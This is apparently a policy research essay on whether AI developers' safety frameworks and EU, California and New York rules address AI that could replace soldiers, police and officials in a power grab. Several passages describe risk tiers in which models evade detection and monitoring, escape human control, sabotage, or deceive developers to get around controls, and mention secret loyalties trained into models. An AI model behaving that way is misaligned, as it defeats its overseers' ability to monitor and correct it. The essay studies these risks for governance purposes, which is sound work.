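OpenAI's tiers for loss of control have a similar problem. A model reaches the second tier if it is about as useful as "an expert human executing complex, sustained tasks" and can reliably evade detection. At the third tier, it surpasses top experts in most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and hides so well that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control. A ruler who wanted to replace his officials would look for skills close to these, but he would fear a model that could evade detection. A model that was excellent at the work and completely obedient would meet only half of each description, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether that would be enough to reach the tier. It also calls most of these tiers exploratory.

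The newer framework also covers only models that OpenAI has released and some internal models whose danger comes from getting around oversight. An executive who used an unreleased model as a private staff might never give it a reason to get around oversight, so the framework might not cover that model.

### Harmful manipulation

Manipulation helps a ruler obtain people's cooperation, while replacement makes it unnecessary. Suppose a general uses AI to fake a video of peaceful protesters carrying weapons. His soldiers may then be willing to shoot, but he still needs them to turn up, and they may discover the truth or refuse anyway. A general with enough robots does not need to convince soldiers. OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation covers election interference and campaigns that undermine democratic processes, so it would include the fake video but not the robots.

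OpenAI has not yet written tiers for this risk. It says its approach is at an early stage and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, especially for influence operations. OpenAI has set a useful precedent by listing a risk before knowing how to measure it. A developer could list cooperation replacement in the same way, although no one could tell from an entry without tiers when to act.

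### How developers look for risks outside their lists

The SaferAI study suggests that most companies have no published method for noticing a risk like this one. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best competitor on each criterion would have scored only 54 percent.

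There are several reasons to treat these totals with caution. AI risk management is young, and the researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard. They assessed what companies had written, so a company would score too low if it tests more than it publishes, and too high if it breaks its promises. They mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

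The scores for having a process to identify kinds of risk not yet listed are more relevant here than the totals. All twelve companies scored between 0 and 10 percent. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harmful things, might reveal some new kinds of risk. Nvidia says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the twelve describes a process designed to find new categories.

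Companies also seldom explain why they leave a risk out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 percent on this. Cohere is unusually explicit about its reasons. It excludes AI systems that act or copy themselves without human control because, it argues, research on whether they could cause real harm is too immature. For most of the others, it is hard to tell whether anyone at the company considered a risk that was left out.

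Better red-teaming might not reveal cooperation replacement. A tester who watches a model process ten thousand permit applications correctly will probably conclude that it is good office software. To see the danger, the tester would have to ask what a ruler could do once the permit officers were gone. Meta's method looks more promising. The company starts with a catastrophic outcome and works out the steps that could lead to it. To apply this method to a coup, Meta would have to ask who carries out each step and whether AI could do it instead. Meta scored 41 percent for this kind of risk modelling, the highest of the twelve.

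SaferAI's standard also appears to omit AI's ability to replace soldiers, police and officials, so a developer would presumably lose no marks for leaving it out. The four areas that Stelling and colleagues suggest are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four.

The basic procedures in these frameworks would not have to change much if a company added these capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, compares companies' policies. The features it describes include schedules for testing, attempts to draw out a model's full abilities, conditions for halting development, and plans for regular revision. A company could apply all of these to a test of police or administrative work, though designing the test would be difficult.

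### Rules about what a model should refuse

Anthropic's constitution is a public document about how its Claude models should behave. The January 2026 version says that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to help them, including soldiers and officials, and that AI could remove this check by doing their work. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with such power grabs, as some soldiers and officials would have done, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution's short list of things Claude must never do includes helping anyone take extreme and illegitimate control of society.

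Anthropic's safety framework supports these rules indirectly. The company plans to search its development logs for training data or methods that depart from the constitution. The search might reveal an attempt to train a secret loyalty into a model, but it would not measure how many officials the model could replace.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In a 2025 version, the company ruled out the use of its models for persecution or mass surveillance. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI treats the first as the foundation. This could be a problem in a government office, where an official may intend to punish an opponent. The model would then have to give more weight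 to avoiding harm or protecting human agency than to the official's intent. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

A written rule does not show whether a model follows it, so developers also test behaviour. They publish many of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic plans systematic assessments of how Claude tends to behave. For its sabotage threshold, it says developers will probably need evidence that their models do not tend to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. The same assessments could test whether a model would help a user seize power. If the model refused every time, that would be evidence that it is unwilling to help, not that it is unable to.

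Suppose a tester asks a model to draft detention orders for 300 opposition activists, and it refuses. She has learned something important about how it behaves, but not whether it could have drafted the orders, checked the addresses and scheduled the arrests without a human clerk. To find out, she would have to give it similar work it had no reason to refuse, such as drafting detention orders for fictional people in a training exercise.

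The difference matters because most of the work of repression looks like ordinary administration. A government could use one copy of a model to find unpaid taxes, another to check building permits and a third to write letters to the people concerned. If officials had chosen only opponents for these checks, each copy might have too little information to detect this. Each could follow its rules while replacing a clerk who might have noticed the pattern in the names.

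A rule also can't be used to track how capable models have become, because the same instruction to refuse can apply to a model that can barely write a letter and to one that could run a police records office. Only a capability test would show when a developer had built the second kind of model, and how much damage an occasional failure to refuse could then do. If that model refused 99 of every 100 requests for unlawful warrants, a government that made five thousand requests a day would still get fifty warrants.

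## Why is this capability missing from the frameworks?

No developer seems to have explained why its safety framework leaves out AI that can replace human enforcers. Some have explained how they choose which risks to cover, and OpenAI has explained why it removed a different political risk, AI persuasion. Their criteria don't clearly exclude AI that replaces enforcers. The best-supported explanations are that there is no accepted test for this capability, and that OpenAI measures severe harm in deaths and financial losses, which leaves out the loss of political freedom.

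### What developers say about choosing risks

The closest thing to a joint explanation is the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The forum is an industry body whose members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It considers frameworks especially useful for risks with four features: the model makes the danger worse than existing tools do, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could be immediate or irreversible.

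The Frontier Model Forum adds that governments generally acknowledge the risks on developers' lists, and that international law already covers some of them. Culture may shape how people see other AI risks, which could be a problem for cooperation replacement. Most governments agree that nerve gas is dangerous, but they disagree about which rulers are legitimate, so a company that sells in many countries would struggle to find a definition of a power grab that they all accept.

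Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to its Frontier AI Framework, covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta considers only risks that meet all four of its criteria. It admits that some catastrophic harms won't meet them all, for example because they unfold gradually or can be partly repaired, and says it handles those through other safety processes. This comes closest to a stated reason for leaving out cooperation replacement, since a government could automate one ministry at a time over ten years, though Meta doesn't give this example.

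Four of OpenAI's five criteria closely match Meta's. OpenAI says Meta's earlier framework partly informed its criteria, so the two companies did not reach the same view independently. *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, dates Meta's framework to February 2025, two months before OpenAI published its criteria.

### Applying the criteria

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How Meta's version differs | Does cooperation replacement meet it? |
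|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the AI capability to severe harm | Testers must be able to simulate a scenario along the path | Yes |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Not a separate criterion | Not yet |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm, without figures | Depends on whether lost political freedom counts |
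| Net new | Nobody could cause the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost without advanced AI | Almost identical | Yes, if the description includes how few people it takes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it | Almost identical | Depends on the route to power |

*Plausible.* Forethought and others have described a causal path to a coup, although the military version is more speculative because it needs capable robots. The Frontier Model Forum warns against too much speculation but accepts unlikely scenarios if the harm would be catastrophic. Meta recognises that the path to a catastrophe involves many things besides the model, and tests whether the model could contribute substantially. Testers would therefore not have to simulate a whole coup, which they could not do, even though Meta's version of this criterion might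 seem to require it.

Cooperation replacement does not meet OpenAI's criterion that a capability be measurable today. For biological weapons, OpenAI divides the process into five stages, from the first idea to release, and tests how much a model helps at each. There are no agreed stages for replacing a police force. A test of office work would show whether a model can process permits, but the score would be the same whether the customer was an honest city council or a dictator. OpenAI's wording allows it to construct new tests, so cooperation replacement could meet the criterion later.

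A coup that killed nobody and left the economy intact would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, even if it ended elections for good. A regime without human enforcers might well kill thousands of people later, but those deaths would count only if the developer included them in its forecast. OpenAI's newer framework gives lower figures as examples: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Meta's definition has no figures, so a permanent dictatorship could qualify. The Frontier Model Forum cites a definition from FEMA, the US emergency agency, that includes extraordinary disruption of government functions. But when it describes what developers prioritise, it mentions only severe harm to many people and large economic losses.

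Coups are much older than AI, so "a general seizes power" would fail the "net new" criterion. "Twenty people seize power without the support of a single battalion" would probably pass, because both companies consider who could cause the outcome and at what cost. A developer that wanted to list cooperation replacement would therefore have to describe the danger in terms of how many people a coup would still need.

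OpenAI and Meta require a risk to be either instantaneous or irremediable. An army of robots could take a capital in a day. The slower route to power consists mostly of steps that a later government could reverse, for example by rehiring its tax inspectors. Only the result, in which nobody is left who can contest the ruler, is irremediable. A developer that looked at the result would therefore include the risk, but one that looked at each step would exclude it, even though a warning would be most useful during the early steps.

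OpenAI and Meta have both been flexible with risks they wanted to include. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement because faster progress could have severe consequences that are hard to predict, and it does not estimate how many people would die. For loss of control, Meta looks for the failure of a control mechanism, such as the ability to monitor a model, rather than trying to list the possible catastrophes. It assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow such a failure. A soldier's ability to refuse orders is also a control mechanism, and a developer could treat its loss in the same way.

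Meta also lists large-scale fraud, in which losses add up across many victims. In one of its examples, AI moves and launders money with so little human help that scam centres can escape the "manual bottlenecks" that now limit them. This is cooperation replacement in a criminal business. If Meta can describe how AI would replace a scam centre's staff, it could presumably also describe how AI would replace a secret police force.

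### How OpenAI dropped persuasion and later covered manipulation

Persuasion is the only political risk whose removal from a framework a developer has publicly justified. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tested how persuasive its models were before releasing them. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, its recent models had reached "medium" by April 2025. Fortune reports that OpenAI had promised not to release any model above that level, so a rating of "high", the next level up, would have blocked a release. But the update that removed persuasion also relaxed this promise, so OpenAI could have kept the category and still released a "high" model with suitable safeguards.

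OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company would handle persuasion outside the framework, through the Model Spec, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. In the framework, OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It mentioned its work with C2PA, a group that develops ways to record where images and other content come from, and its support for related state laws in Florida and California. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was for catastrophic risks and was only part of the company's safety work.

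Courtney Radsch, a researcher at Brookings and other institutions, told Fortune that OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion from its framework ignored context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that offers tools against AI-manipulated content, wondered whether OpenAI was simply pursuing revenue. Others thought the change was reasonable. An AI safety researcher who did not work for OpenAI told Fortune that persuasion was hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with weapons or hacking. AI Lab Watch, which strongly criticised other parts of the new framework, thought removing persuasion seemed right. It worried more about models deceiving people than changing their views.

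The same reasons could keep cooperation replacement out of a framework. The damage is mainly to institutions, testing is difficult, and laws may offer a better remedy than safeguards in a model. But OpenAI's alternative would work less well here. If OpenAI closes the account of someone running a fake-news campaign, the campaign has to find another tool. Closing a ministry's account after the ministry has dismissed its staff might halt public services, and the ministry would have strong reasons to find a less demanding supplier.

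In May 2026, OpenAI covered harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. The published Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still treats as its foundation, continues to omit persuasion. This is good evidence that regulation can lead a developer to restore a risk category, although OpenAI does not say it would have left manipulation out otherwise.

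Regulation had a much smaller effect on testing. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks in the new framework, but for manipulation it still prefers to monitor the risk after release, much as it promised when it dropped persuasion. So far, regulation has produced a public definition and a commitment to work on the problem, but it has not restored the pre-release tests that OpenAI gave up in 2025.

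Regulators can also hesitate over a political risk. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, some members of the European Parliament were objecting, according to Fortune, that the draft code of practice for the EU's AI law made tests for disinformation and harm to democracy voluntary. A legal requirement that named cooperation replacement would probably get it into frameworks, but legislators would have to require testing explicitly if they wanted that too.

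### How experts rank the concentration of power

The best available evidence suggests that experts do not consider the concentration of power a minor risk. If they did, developers might reasonably omit it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts from 37 countries, in which participants answered anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

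The experts considered 24 kinds of risk for the following five years. For each risk in their own field, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Saeri and colleagues gave "authoritarian lock-in" as an example of this last kind of damage, which has no equivalent in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

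| Risk | Mean severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | Chance of catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations | Experts who put it among their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |

Power centralization had the fourth-highest mean severity, just behind the two other risks in the table and competition between developers, and was the second most common top concern. The differences among the top risks are too small to mean much. The 95 percent confidence interval for a catastrophe from power centralization runs from 12.1 to 24.8 percent and overlaps the intervals for both other risks in the table. With pragmatic mitigations, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at 9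 percent, slightly below power centralization. Developers already list misalignment under loss of control.

The percentages are less reliable. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be unusually worried. The experts disagreed especially widely about power centralization and some other risks with no historical record.

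The category is also much broader than cooperation replacement. It covers power and resources concentrating in groups that own or have access to powerful AI, and the unequal distribution of benefits that follows. An expert worried about monopolies could rate it highly without thinking about police officers. The study supports paying attention to concentrated power, but it doesn't show that experts want this threshold.

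Saeri and colleagues also give a reason to keep the subject out of safety frameworks. They argue that risks such as power centralization persist because of economies of scale in computing and links between commercial and political power. Safeguards in a model cannot fix these problems, they say, which belong to competition policy, labour protection and government. This argument is convincing for market power, but a government that wanted to protect the independence of its police would still need to know when AI could do their work, and developers are well placed to find out. The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI high or primary responsibility for almost all of the risks.

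### Governments and executives as suspects

Developers built their frameworks largely around outsiders who misuse a model. The Frontier Model Forum says the frameworks place more emphasis on misuse than safety rules in industries such as aviation do. For weapons, developers are particularly concerned that AI could give people with few resources abilities that only a few well-resourced groups have had. By contrast, a president who wants to replace his police with AI already has the power to have people arrested, and wants to stop depending on the officers who make the arrests.

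Some safeguards also work best against outsiders. OpenAI, for example, describes trust-based access, in which a developer gives a capable model only to people it trusts not to cause severe harm. An interior ministry would probably pass such a check more easily than an anonymous student.

However, these frameworks do not limit possible threats to outsiders. Meta considers both state and non-state actors in its threat scenarios. OpenAI says its approach to the most dangerous capabilities must withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". Anthropic recommends protection even against a company's chief executive. These developers could therefore add cooperation replacement to their frameworks without changing whom they regard as a possible threat.

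Companies would have more trouble enforcing a threshold for this capability, because the people who might misuse it run the procedure. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. AI Lab Watch expects OpenAI to do whatever its leaders want and doubts that any of these bodies could stop them. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer can approve a model for deployment and also receives all whistleblower reports about breaches of the framework. Meta plans to send summaries of risks from internal use to "relevant authorities" where appropriate. These could expose an executive who was misusing the AI, but would be much less useful if the authorities themselves were misusing it.

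Independent checks are weak elsewhere too. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks, seven received zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. The focus on outsiders therefore better explains how developers chose their safeguards than why they left this risk off their lists.

### Automating work is what developers sell

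A threshold for replacing officials would cover much of what developers hope to sell. Reading a file, applying a rule and writing a letter are ordinary office tasks, and a model that can process applications for housing benefit can also process a list of people to evict. The Frontier Model Forum recognises that beneficial and dangerous capabilities are often closely related, and gives the example of biological research. Biology companies are only some of a developer's customers, but almost every customer wants AI that can do office work. A low threshold would apply to every good assistant, and a strict response to crossing it could damage the developer's main business.

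Developers have nevertheless set thresholds for abilities they want their products to have. OpenAI's first threshold for AI self-improvement describes a model that works like a capable engineering assistant. The framework requires stronger security for such a model but doesn't stop OpenAI from selling it. OpenAI also says that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. In the newer framework, OpenAI includes expert-level performance on complex tasks in its description of loss of control. A developer could similarly report a model that can replace officials or impose conditions on certain customers.

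Choosing that response would still be harder than for biological weapons. A developer can refuse a small set of biological questions and lose few customers. Lawful and unlawful office work often look alike, so a filter that checks only the request may not be able to tell them apart. The developer would need to know who was using the model, under what authority and how many officials it was replacing. This is one reason cooperation replacement fits awkwardly into frameworks that focus on what a model can do.

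### Nobody has an accepted test

The documents most directly support the lack of a test as an explanation, because OpenAI tracks only capabilities it can measure. Measurement is also a problem for other AI risks. The Frontier Model Forum says estimates of severe AI risks are generally less quantitative than those in nuclear engineering, where experts can use records of past failures. It also warns that companies have limited evidence about how AI might cause extreme harm.

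The lack of a test explains why OpenAI does not track cooperation replacement, but not why the company isn't researching it under the same framework. The framework has a second list, Research Categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but that OpenAI cannot yet measure rigorously. OpenAI promises to study how such harm might happen, develop better tests and publish summaries where feasible. Nuclear and radiological weapons are on this list. OpenAI says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, yet it kept the subject and planned to consult US national security officials.

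Other developers have allowed for risks that have no established tests. Meta identifies some possible catastrophic outcomes that it cannot measure without more research. The Frontier Model Forum lists advanced autonomous behaviour among the areas of emerging consensus, but says there are no established ways to assess it.

OpenAI already studies long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, because of dangers such as cyberattacks. This research could also help with a test for replacing officials, since a model would need a similar ability to run an investigation from the first tip to the final report. Researchers would still have to add tests for the parts of police work that require legal authority or physical force.

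The capability's omission from the frameworks may also partly explain why there is no test for it. A company that doesn't list a risk has little reason to pay for a way to measure it, and without a measure the risk stays off the list. This seems to have happened to the coup evaluations that Stix and colleagues proposed.

### Listing the risk could offend customers

Unlike a threshold for biological weapons, which offends few customers, a threshold for AI that can replace soldiers and police implies that a developer's government customers might misuse the technology. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense showed how expensive a disagreement with a government customer can become, and gave executives at other companies a reason to avoid a similar fight.

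It is plausible that developers left this risk out to protect their contracts or avoid political attacks, but the evidence is circumstantial. No developer's published documents seem to show either motive. The Frontier Model Forum's preference for risks that many governments acknowledge fits this explanation, but it would also fit a more innocent one, since technical tests are easier to write for a harm that everyone defines in the same way.

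Anthropic's behaviour is evidence that fear of governments is not the main reason the capability is missing. The company and its chief executive have both warned publicly about this danger, and the company refused the Pentagon's terms, yet its framework still has no threshold for the capability. Anthropic had already taken most of the political risk that adding one would bring, though it may want to avoid a second dispute.

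A developer could also write the entry without accusing anyone. OpenAI includes election interference in its definition of harmful manipulation without naming a party or a government. A threshold for replacing officials could likewise apply to all customers, so that a city council would answer the same questions as an army. Legal requirements would make this easier, because a company could tell a minister who objected that the law required it to ask. Legislators would first have to pass them, possibly against the wishes of the ministries that buy the systems.

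## What do current laws and codes make developers report?

No current law clearly requires a developer to tell a government that its model can replace most of a ministry's staff. In the European Union, a developer must report this if the developer itself decides that the model creates a systemic risk of concentrated power. Laws in California and New York are narrower and cover deaths, injuries and property damage from a short list of causes. The US federal government has a voluntary accord with AI companies.

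To compare the laws, suppose a ministry employs 4,000 people to pay benefits, collect debts and decide appeals. A developer tests a new model on this casework and finds that 40 people could run the ministry with its help. No government has bought the model yet, and it has harmed no one.

| Report | What it covers | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Model Report | Every risk the developer identifies as systemic, always including four named ones | When the model goes on the market; updates within five business days of approval | AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
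| EU: serious incident | Harm that has happened, such as a death, a major cyber breach or a violation of fundamental rights law | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | As above |
| California: transparency report | The model's intended uses; for large developers, also assessments of catastrophic risk | When the developer releases the model | The public | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
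| California: internal use | Catastrophic risk from a large developer's own use of its models | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | As above |
| California: critical safety incident | Harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases of theft, loss of control or deception | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | As above |
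| New York: transparency report | As in California | When the developer releases the model | The public | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones, for large developers |
| New York: internal use | As in California | Every three months, or another schedule the state accepts | An office in the Department of Financial Services | As above |
| New York: critical safety incident | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same office; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | As above |

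These rules apply only to developers of very large models. The California and New York laws cover models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European rules generally start at 10^25 operations. None of these rules would normally cover a smaller model that could do the same casework.

### Two kinds of risk in the European Code

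The EU's AI Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how they can comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must keep assessing risks and adding safeguards until every systemic risk is acceptable.

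Appendix 1.4 of the Code lists four risks that a developer must always treat as systemic, even if it thinks one of them is remote: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer compiles its own list of other possible risks and decides which of them are systemic.

Appendix 1.1 of the Code gives examples that developers "will draw upon" when they compile their own lists of risks. These include threats to privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes, and "risks from concentration of power". To follow the Code, a developer that signed it must therefore consider concentration of power, but it may conclude that the risk is not systemic for its model and take no further action.

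| What the developer must do | For one of the four fixed risks | For concentration of power, if the developer identifies it as systemic | For concentration of power, if the developer rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model for this risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Set measurable risk levels | Yes | Yes, unless such levels do not suit the risk | No |
| Decide before release that the risk is acceptable | Yes | Yes | No |
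| Send all relevant test results to the AI Office | Yes | Yes | Not clearly |

Unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Code requires a developer to include a systemic risk even if nobody can measure it yet. If measurable levels do not suit concentration of power, the developer can use other criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It could, for example, ask a panel of constitutional lawyers and former officials to judge the danger. It would still have to use the best available tests but would not need a single agreed score.

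### Would the developer have to identify the risk?

What developers must report depends mainly on the AI Act's three-part definition of systemic risk, which the European Commission reproduces in the Code.

First, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This requirement gives the developer its best argument against reporting. If models that have been on sale for a year can already run the ministry, the developer can say that the danger comes from ordinary office software. The argument fails if only the newest models can do the work.

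Second, the risk must have a significant impact on the European market. Political harm can count, because the impact can result from "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm need not have happened yet, so the developer would have to consider what a government could foreseeably do with a ministry that had lost 99 percent of its staff.

The last part requires that the harm can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning through the companies that build on the model and their customers. A model that can run one benefits ministry can probably run many, so this part is easy to meet.

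Other passages in the Code strengthen the case for identifying the risk. When developers decide which risks are systemic, they consider whether the harm would be hard to reverse and whether a few actors could cause it. Both criteria fit concentration of power well. Developers also consider model features that could create a systemic risk, such as the ability to work autonomously, plan far ahead and use software tools. One such feature is "lawlessness", a tendency to act without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have. An official who receives an unlawful order has such duties. If the developer's tests also showed that the model would carry out such an order, the developer would find it much harder to reject the risk.

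A developer could still reject it in good faith. Governments have lawful reasons to automate casework, and faster decisions help people who are waiting for benefits. The danger depends on who runs the ministry and on whether courts and auditors still work. Under the Code's recitals, developers should settle doubts about the appendix in good faith, according to how probable and severe the harm is. But the people making this judgement work for the company that wants to sell the model.

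### What the AI Office would learn

A developer must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the developer had identified concentration of power as a systemic risk, the report would have to include all the test results that help explain that risk, along with the tasks, the scoring and, where possible, how the model compared with people. The developer would also supply at least five random samples of the model's work from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asked. If a test had the model decide benefit claims, officials could read some of its decisions and judge how much of a caseworker's job it had done.

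If the developer had rejected the risk, the AI Office would still receive some information. Every Model Report gives a general description of the model's capabilities and expected uses, and explains how the developer looked for the kinds of risk listed in Appendix 1.1. A careful reader might notice "public administration" among the expected uses and ask questions. But the developer could probably describe its process in a few paragraphs without mentioning that 40 people could now run the ministry.

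So the developer must report the finding in full only if it identifies the risk as systemic. Its best argument against identifying it that way is that the risk is not "specific to the high-impact capabilities".

A developer has to submit a Model Report only once it puts a model on the market, so a company that kept a model for its own executives would not have to submit one. Developers also redact anything that national security laws require them to withhold, so an American company might have to leave out details of its work for an intelligence agency, where replacing staff could matter most.

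Developers must update the report if they have reason to think that a risk they accepted is no longer acceptable. A material change in how people use the model can be such a reason. If the developer learned that the ministry had bought the model and dismissed its staff, it might have to reconsider its original judgement and tell the AI Office.

The duty to report serious incidents would not apply to the finding, because there has been no incident. It might not apply to the dismissals either. If the ministry later used the model to cut off benefits to government critics, this could violate EU law protecting fundamental rights. The developer would then have to report it within 15 days of learning that its model was involved.

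### How the Code looks in developers' own documents

The August 2025 version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* shows how an imaginary developer could put the Code into practice. The developer reviews risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and concentration of power is among the examples. It "always" selects the four fixed risks for analysis, and it selects others according to their likely scale, how quickly they could develop and how hard the harm would be to repair. It also promises to explain in its model cards which risks it considered and why it included or excluded them.

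This promise goes further than the Code, under which developers publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. If real developers adopted METR's wording, outsiders could read why a company had rejected concentration of power and challenge its reasons.

In November 2025 METR revised the document and removed the sentence with the examples from the passage on reviewing risks. The imaginary developer still reviews risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so it could still identify concentration of power as a risk on its own. METR changed much else, and the omission doesn't necessarily mean that it now considers this risk less important. But a developer that copied the newer passage without checking Appendix 1.1 could easily overlook the risk. METR also warns that the draft is not state of the art and does not reduce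 risks to acceptable levels.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its public summary for the EU, covers the four fixed risks but does not explain whether the company considered concentration of power. The AI Office receives developers' frameworks without redactions, so it may know more than the public.

The framework uses the same figures for deaths and financial losses as California's law. The EU definition has no figures. A developer that treated California's figures as a minimum in Europe would miss most harm to democratic institutions.

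### California's list of catastrophes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers "catastrophic risk". A risk counts only if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
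- evade the control of its developer or user;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would, if a person did it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft.

California's law would not require the developer to report the casework finding. Running a ministry with 40 people does not in itself injure anyone or destroy property. The developer might foresee that a future ruler would use the ministry to ruin his opponents, but it would have to show that this fits one of the three kinds of conduct. The words "doing any of the following" make the list closed, so the law has no equivalent of the European examples that a developer must draw on.

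The third kind of conduct comes closest. A ministry with almost no staff may well have no meaningful human oversight of individual decisions. If its model confiscated the homes of a ruler's opponents, this might amount to theft or extortion, which the law would cover if one incident could cause more than $1 billion in losses. Unlawful imprisonment is not a listed crime, so a model that issued 10,000 unlawful detention orders would fall outside this part of the definition unless the arrests also involved a crime that is listed.

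SB 53 also has two exceptions for the federal government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. The first exception would not cover an unlawful seizure of power, but it might cover the steps before one, since an agency can usually replace its staff with software lawfully. A California State Assembly analysis of changes to the bill shows that legislators added this exception while narrowing the text. They also merged the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of catastrophic risk, so the law no longer defines a dangerous capability separately from the harm it could cause.

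Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. These summaries are limited by the same definition of catastrophic risk, which would not cover an executive replacing his staff with an obedient model, because he would not be using it to make weapons or commit one of the listed crimes.

The list of critical safety incidents does not cover the ability to replace soldiers, police or officials either. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that did its casework honestly and obeyed every instruction would not fit that description.

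The finding might still appear indirectly in the transparency report that developers publish when they release a model. They must state the model's intended uses, which could include government casework. Readers would learn that the developer hoped to sell to ministries, but not how few people a ministry would need once it used the model.

### Making a voluntary promise enforceable

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and the state's Attorney General can sue one that does not. If a company voluntarily added a threshold for AI that can replace officials to its framework and then ignored it, the Attorney General might be able to seek a penalty of up to $1 million. This is uncertain because the law defines these frameworks as procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The company could argue that a promise about anything else was not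 legally part of the framework.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. An employee is probably the most likely source for an internal test result. But SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. An engineer who revealed the casework finding would probably have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

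### New York's version

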